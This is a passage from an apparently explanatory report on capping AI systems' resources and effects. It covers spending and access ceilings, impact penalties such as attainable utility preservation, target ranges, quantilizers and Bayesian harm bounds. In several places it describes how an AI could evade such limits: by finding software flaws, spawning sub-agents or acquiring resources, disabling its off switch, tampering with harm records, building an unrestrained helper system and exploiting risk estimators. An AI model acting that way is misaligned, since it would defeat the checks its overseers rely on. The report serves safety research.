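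A ceiling on computing loosens more slowly than one on money, because it excludes the effect of cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. It still loosens as algorithms improve, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold annual improvement to better algorithms. The rate also depends on what the ceiling counts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw capacity supported nearly 1.8 times as much agent work. Ceilings on time and copies need indexing too, and capping either without the other makes little sense.

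Withheld access is different because most access isn't a resource that a better model can use more efficiently. If the system has no account that can delete backups, a cheaper or faster model still can't delete them by the ordinary route. A more capable model could get around the limit only by the unusual routes in the first table. Those are a serious concern because recent models are good at finding software flaws, but a developer can fix a flaw or remove a connection without making the model worse at its work.

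The third-generation model from the break-in example shows how access limits and relative limits can combine. With that model as the reference, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do up to 5 units of expected harm. The developer would accept only 0.001, which no relative limit could achieve alone. Suppose a network barrier stops all but one in 10,000 of the reference's otherwise successful break-ins. The reference's expected harm then falls from 0.05 to 0.000005 units, and the quantilizer's falls to at most 0.0005, which the developer would accept.

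The barrier strengthens a KL budget much less. Successful break-ins now have a probability of one in 200 million under the reference, but a budget of 10 nats could still allow them 56 percent of the time if success depends on what the system writes.

### What tight ceilings cost

Gundlach and colleagues also looked at the best score available under various spending limits, which gives some idea of how much performance a tight budget sacrifices. On AIME, a school mathematics contest, the best score for ten cents was about the same as the best score for a dollar three months earlier. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software, the budget also made fairly little difference to progress, though there were only 21 data points. It made more difference on GPQA, where scores under a fixed budget rose about half as fast as scores without one.

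On some tasks, a tight spending ceiling delays useful work by a few months, which many firms could accept. But it may delay harmful work of similar difficulty by only a few months too.

The study sorted models by the cost of a complete run, but a real ceiling can stop a run halfway. How much that wastes depends on how the work is organized. Sumner's agents translated all of Bun before any of it ran, and the first attempt to compile the whole program revealed about 16,000 errors. A ceiling reached then would have left the team with a large bill and no working program. GitHub replaced one component at a time and kept releasing the product, so an early stop would have left a working mixture of old and new code. Under a firm ceiling, developers would have good reason to prefer GitHub's approach even where it is slower.

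Human approval can take far more time. The Bun port included 6,502 separate changes. At five minutes each, having a person approve them would have taken 542 hours, or more than 13 working weeks. The agents made 695 changes in the busiest hour, enough to occupy one reviewer for 58 hours. Sumner instead had at least two other copies of Claude review each change, and read a good deal of the code himself. The port still introduced 19 known faults that users or developers found later.

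GitHub grouped its changes into 128 batches and had people review them, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The project took about nine times as long as Bun's. Human review probably explains only part of the difference, because the programs differed and GitHub's team was releasing new versions throughout.

Approval takes much less work when it covers only a few kinds of action. The firm could let its system move files freely but require a signature for deleting backups, opening accounts or changing suppliers. An administrator might then see two or three requests a month.

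Withholding access also prevents some useful work. A translation like Bun's mainly needs the old code, a compiler and the tests, so it could probably do without the open internet. Research is harder to isolate because a model with web search can solve problems that others can't, as the FrontierMath results showed. The bill-cutting system can't switch suppliers if it can't contact them.

### Splitting the work and finding more resources

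A ceiling on each agent does little to limit the total if the system can start more agents. If each sub-agent can spend $100, an orchestrator with 300 of them can spend $30,000. The Bun port cost about $2,600 for each of the 64 copies running at its peak, so a $3,000 limit per copy wouldn't have stopped it. Falling prices make it easier to run more agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents in the near future if they run on cheap models.

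The obvious reply is to pool the ceiling, so that an orchestrator and everything it starts draw on one account. This is much easier than pooling a KL budget, because adding up invoices doesn't require any model's action probabilities. It also covers outside models and ordinary planning software, provided the firm pays for them. However, the ceiling has to apply to total spending for as long as the danger lasts. If it resets every month, a plan that needs $1,000 can proceed at $100 a month for ten months.

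Pooling is harder when the copies work for different customers. Each of 300 firms could keep its own system under a strict ceiling, and none would see the combined total. The company that runs the models could see that total, but only for the models it runs.

A system can also acquire resources during a task. It might earn money, sign up for free trials, use idle machines elsewhere in the firm, or persuade an employee to pay for something. A developer can try to cap everything the system controls instead of only what the firm gave it, but that requires knowing what it controls. Blocking the means of acquiring more, such as opening accounts, receiving payments or logging in to other machines, is usually simpler. Without those access limits, a system that found the flaw in the supplier's billing software could use any amount of computing while its recorded spending stayed at zero.

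## Can effects on the world be capped directly, and at what cost?

Researchers have capped AI systems' effects in small simulated worlds, but nobody has a measure of effects that would be reliable for a capable system in the real world. Unlike ceilings on money and access, which limit a system's resources, a ceiling on effects would limit the outcome however the system brought it about, so it needn't loosen as the reference policy improves. Researchers have tried to build such a ceiling by penalizing a system's impact, by giving it a target range instead of a score to maximize, and by blocking actions whose estimated chance of harm is too high.

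### Comparing the world with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system this objective:

U = u − μR

Here u is the reward for the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. The reward u has an upper limit, so it can never be large enough to justify an enormous impact, and the penalty works as a ceiling on impact. For example, if u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 10, any plan with an impact above 0.1 scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing.

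"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact by comparing the world with one in which the AI never turned on. To make this alternative a real possibility, the switch-on signal passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Both worlds are described by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The impact measure, R, is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any combination of values. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of these variables.

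Measuring impact by changes in probability helps keep chaotic effects from counting as large impacts. For example, an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter might swing a very close election. But if nobody could have predicted which way, making the breakfast hardly changes the probability of each result, so it counts as low impact.

Taken literally, though, this formula could give a tiny result even if the AI changed almost everything. With billions of variables, every exact combination of values is extremely unlikely in either world, so even the largest difference in probability could be tiny. Adding up the differences over all combinations would catch this, but the sum would also be large for any harmless change that was predictable enough.

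### Keeping other options open

A more practical approach is to measure what an action makes impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) measures how much harder each possible state of the world is for the agent to reach than if it had not acted, and averages these losses. Breaking a vase is penalized because it puts every state with an intact vase out of reach. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to one particular state, gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

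Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a broader measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could eventually collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in situation s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward is then:

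R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · [Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Q_i(s, ∅)]

R is the ordinary task reward, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The numerator measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve the auxiliary goals. For instance, deleting the backups would reduce the bill-cutting system's ability to achieve any goal that involves recovering old files, even if nobody had listed backups as something to protect. Gains in ability also count, because an agent penalized only for losses would incur no penalty for avoiding being switched off.

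### How the scaling can loosen the limit

The denominator is what the agent could achieve for the auxiliary goals if it did nothing for one step, so it grows with the agent's ability. Turner and colleagues divide by it because the units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary. But the division makes a measure that looks absolute depend on capability. Suppose a weak agent could collect 100 units of auxiliary reward and a strong one 10,000. An action that changes the total by 50 units has a penalty of 0.5λ for the weak agent and 0.005λ for the strong one. If a developer upgraded the agent without changing λ, the same penalty would permit changes 100 times as large.

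The limit can also loosen within a single task, through the same compounding that reference resets produce. An agent that increases its ability by 10 percent at each step incurs a penalty of 0.1λ per step. After 50 steps, its ability has grown 117-fold for a total penalty of 5λ, while the same growth in one step would have incurred a penalty of 116λ.

A developer can avoid it by fixing the unit in advance, and later versions of AUP dropped the division. Another proposal is to divide by what the agent would lose by pausing for one step, since that loss can stay small even when the agent's total ability is enormous. The measure still depends partly on capability in both cases, because in practice the agent has to estimate Q. If its estimates miss that an action would give it control of the supplier's servers, the measure won't include that change.

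### Tests of impact measures

The first tests used gridworlds, which are small boards of squares. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the researchers measured impact from the starting state, using relative reachability or AUP's measure, the agent took the sushi off the belt to keep the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change.

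In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. When the researchers measured impact against a world in which the agent had never acted, most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks in that world, so saving it counted as impact.

The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only, given everything the agent had already done. With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability and AUP's measure both performed nearly as well as possible in the sushi and vase tests and in a third that involved pushing a box.

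Turner and colleagues tested agents in five gridworlds, including one in which the agent could disable its off switch. AUP got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learning agent in two. However, relative reachability used the older baseline and penalized only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five with the stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains as well, so the comparison is stronger evidence about these two design choices than about which measure is better. The successful AUP agent also had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test.

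Surprisingly, random auxiliary goals worked, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues think this is because most goals depend on many of the same things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals tends to preserve what people care about too.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which cells live and die by simple rules. The tests used a single auxiliary goal and no scaling. Side effects were disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignored. In the task where new cells appeared at random, AUP earned 111 percent of an ordinary agent's reward with 39 percent of its side effects. AUP did worse in other tasks. In one, it reduced side effects by only a quarter, and in another it caused 63 percent of the ordinary agent's side effects while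 earning less reward.

The next table shows what happened in an easier task as they strengthened the penalty.

| Final penalty strength λ | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first half of the side effects barely reduced the reward, but removing most of the rest eliminated nearly all of it. At the strongest setting, the agent stopped moving.

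### What followed

For language-model agents, research has mostly moved from general measures of impact to checks on particular actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that replace an agent's real tools with simulated ones, so researchers can see risky actions without real consequences. It also describes software that blocks hard-to-reverse actions or gives each action only the permissions it needs. These controls resemble the access limits in the previous section, and they require someone to decide which actions are dangerous.

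*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the general approach of AUP but replaces the auxiliary goals with several overseers, such as smaller language models, that score each possible action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action, multiplied by λ.

Their main addition is a way to set λ from a target rate of bad outcomes. After each step, λ rises by η × (loss − target), where η is a step size. If η is 0.1 and the target is 5 percent, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095, and each step with no loss lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 steps with no loss to offset one violation, which holds the long-run rate to about one in 20. This guarantee assumes that the default action is always harmless and that the system always chooses it when made cautious enough.

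They tested this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. In one game, an agent without a limit had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average reward of 54.0. With a 15 percent target, the rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same. With a 5 percent target, the rate fell to 6.2 percent and the reward to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 it earned by always taking the safest action.

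The method lets the developer choose an absolute rate of harm without knowing the right penalty in advance, but it tightens the limit only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati note that this makes it poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, which matter most when the reference is highly capable.

### Aiming for a range instead of a maximum

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that don't maximize a score, because its researchers think maximizing is unsafe unless the score perfectly matches what people want. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which Heitzig co-wrote, describes one such agent. Its user sets an acceptable range, called an aspiration, for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, the user could ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than one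 euro each.

In outline, the agent works like this:

1. Before starting, it uses a model of the world to estimate which expected totals it could reach from each situation.
2. In each situation, it picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes.
3. It also picks candidates that would pull the expected totals in other directions.
4. It chooses among the candidates at random, with probabilities that keep the expected totals in range. The freely picked action gets the highest probability that the range permits.
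5. After acting, it works out a new range for the rest of the task.

Suppose the firm asks for an average saving of between $3,000 and $4,000. The system can still pick "switch suppliers", which saves $6,000, if it balances it with "compress files", which saves $1,000. If it switches suppliers 60 percent of the time and compresses files the other 40 percent, the average saving is $4,000, the top of the range.

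The main advantage is the freedom in step 2. A maximizer has to take the highest-scoring action, whereas this agent can hit its target in many ways and can prefer the safer ones. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that keep the world predictable or stay close to a default policy in KL divergence. They recommend that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely, rather than simply minimize any of these measures, because optimizing an imperfect safety measure could also have unintended consequences.

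A target range doesn't loosen as the agent improves. If the firm asks for $4,000 in savings, a more capable agent gains nothing from a plan that saves $9,000. But the range applies to averages, so the agent could meet it by deleting the backups 40 percent of the time and otherwise doing nothing, which saves $3,600 on average. Safety therefore depends mostly on how the agent chooses among the plans that hit the target, and a better agent will have more dangerous plans to choose from.

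The method also requires a correct model with a finite list of situations, none of which the agent can revisit. If the user can name the harms in advance, the range can apply directly to their probabilities, for example by requiring that the chance of losing the backups be at most 1 percent. This sets an absolute ceiling on harm, but the ceiling is only as reliable as the model's predictions.

### A ceiling on the probability of harm

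Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider how to set such a ceiling when nobody knows which model of the world is correct. Like the pessimistic imitator described earlier, their safeguard keeps many weighted theories, and it uses the same rule to decide which are credible. The smaller the rule's threshold α, the more theories count. The safeguard blocks an action if any credible theory gives that action more than the permitted chance of harm. The bound is:

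P(harm | action, true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, theory i) among credible theories i

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting weight.

For example, suppose three credible theories have weights of 60, 35 and 5 percent, and under them an action's chance of harm is 0.01, 0.1 and 5 percent, respectively. The weighted average is about 0.3 percent, but a safeguard with a ceiling of 1 percent would block the action because the third estimate exceeds it. The guarantee requires this caution because the theory with the lowest weight might be the true one.

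It can also make the system useless. If the true theory started with a weight of one in 1,000 and the developer wants 99 percent confidence, α has to be below one in 100,000, so theories with very little support can block an action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a payout was too high. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a simpler safeguard that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

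The test also shows why a ceiling has to cover the whole task. Each game lasted up to 25 steps. If every step had a 10 percent chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one would be 93 percent. Keeping the chance for the whole game to 1 percent would require a ceiling of about 0.04 percent per step.

The guarantee fails if the true theory isn't on the list, and it also depends on how people record harm. The theories "harm happened" and "someone recorded harm" predict the same data until the recording system fails. An agent that relied on the second theory might look for ways to tamper with the records. With a small enough α, both theories should stay credible, and a safeguard that treats tampering as harm could then block the first attempt.

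Bengio and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. If a more capable agent is better at finding the estimator's mistakes and the estimator doesn't improve too, the probability ceiling becomes less strict in practice, even though the permitted probability stays the same. The ceiling also doesn't limit how bad the harm can be, so the developer would have to lower it as the worst possible outcome grew.

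### Why absolute ceilings are hard to set

Most impact measures need a baseline, and choosing one can be as hard as choosing the reference policy for a relative limit. Doing nothing is one possible baseline, but it isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the agent stops steering. Measured against that baseline, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it works only for driving. The more a baseline describes sensible behaviour for a particular task, the more it resembles a reference policy.

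The stepwise baseline removed the incentive to undo good work, but it starts over at each step, so a cap on each step's impact allows any total impact if the task is long enough. For example, a system that shortened the backup period by one day each morning might never have a large impact on any one morning. The developer could cap the accumulated impact instead, but a system that runs for years would eventually use up its allowance and have to stop unless someone reset the allowance. The cap would also have to cover all copies of the system together, because 300 copies with small effects can have a large combined effect.

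The highest-scoring plans that a ceiling permits will also often be those that nearly exceed it or whose effects the measure understates. AUP, for example, measures only the agent's own abilities. An agent could build a second system that pursued the task without restraint and held the agent back, so that the agent's measured abilities hardly changed.

### Could a capped system do enough good?

Some of the best things an AI could do would have very large effects. A cure for a common cancer, for example, would change how long people live, what hospitals do and how governments spend money. *Mild optimization* argues that if very good long-run outcomes are improbable as things stand, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of them, and an impact measure may penalize them as high impact.

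Armstrong and Levinstein respond by making exceptions for specific benefits. They point out that people often have a much clearer idea of the good effect they want than of all the bad effects they want to avoid. This approach seems reasonable for a well-defined product, such as the formula for a drug, but it is less convincing for open-ended goals, because a large benefit has many further consequences and the developer would have to decide which to exempt.

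Taylor asked whether an organization with a superintelligent but limited system, such as a quantilizer, could use it to greatly reduce the risk from AI, for example by shutting down other people's dangerous projects. Nobody has worked out what abilities that would take. If it would take more than a limited system can do, making one system safe by limiting it would not remove the danger from others.

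A developer that adopts a strict ceiling alone also risks losing customers. In the text game, the 5 percent target reduced the agent's reward by about a quarter, and in a coding test by Overman and Bayati, the same target roughly halved the number of problems solved. Customers might accept such a loss to avoid harm to themselves, but they have less reason to if the harm would fall on other people. If the developer has a fifth of the market, its ceiling can prevent at most the harm from that fifth, and less if customers move to rivals without one. So the case for very strict ceilings is much stronger if competitors adopt them too. Mild ceilings may not require agreement among competitors, since the loosest target in the text game did not measurably reduce the agent's reward.

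### Using both kinds of limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *Mild optimization* that low impact and mild optimization each make up for a weakness in the other. A mild optimizer is less likely to find a flaw in the impact measure, and the impact limit rules out easy plans with enormous effects.

In the example of the ten bill-cutting actions from the section on quantilizers, suppose the firm adds a ceiling meant to block any action with a hidden cost above $10,000. The ceiling blocks deleting the backups, but a flaw in it lets the system turn off security logging.

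| System | Expected saving ($) | Expected hidden cost ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 9,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Maximizer with the flawed ceiling | 7,000 | 100,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 4,712 | 3,090 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1, with the flawed ceiling | 4,707 | 1,090 |

The maximizer takes the action that the ceiling missed every time, while the quantilizer takes it less than 1 percent of the time. Adding the ceiling to the quantilizer removes about two thirds of its hidden cost and reduces savings by only $5.

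Taylor's quantilizer theorem explains why this works. If the system removes the blocked actions and then quantilizes over the rest, its expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm that the ceiling misses when the reference acts alone. A developer can therefore use an imperfect ceiling, as long as it misses little of the reference's harm.

Like the network barrier in the previous section, a ceiling on harm could make even the third-generation model acceptable as a reference. If the ceiling stopped all but one in 1,000 of the break-ins that would otherwise succeed, the model's expected harm would fall from 0.05 to 0.00005 units. A developer who accepts an expected harm of 0.001 units could then use a quantilizer with q as low as 0.05.

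But the developer has to measure how much harm the ceiling misses, and measure it again after every upgrade, because a better reference may write more plans that get past the ceiling even without optimization. If the new reference got ten times as many break-ins past the ceiling, its own expected harm would be 0.0005 units, and the smallest acceptable q would rise from 0.05 to 0.5.
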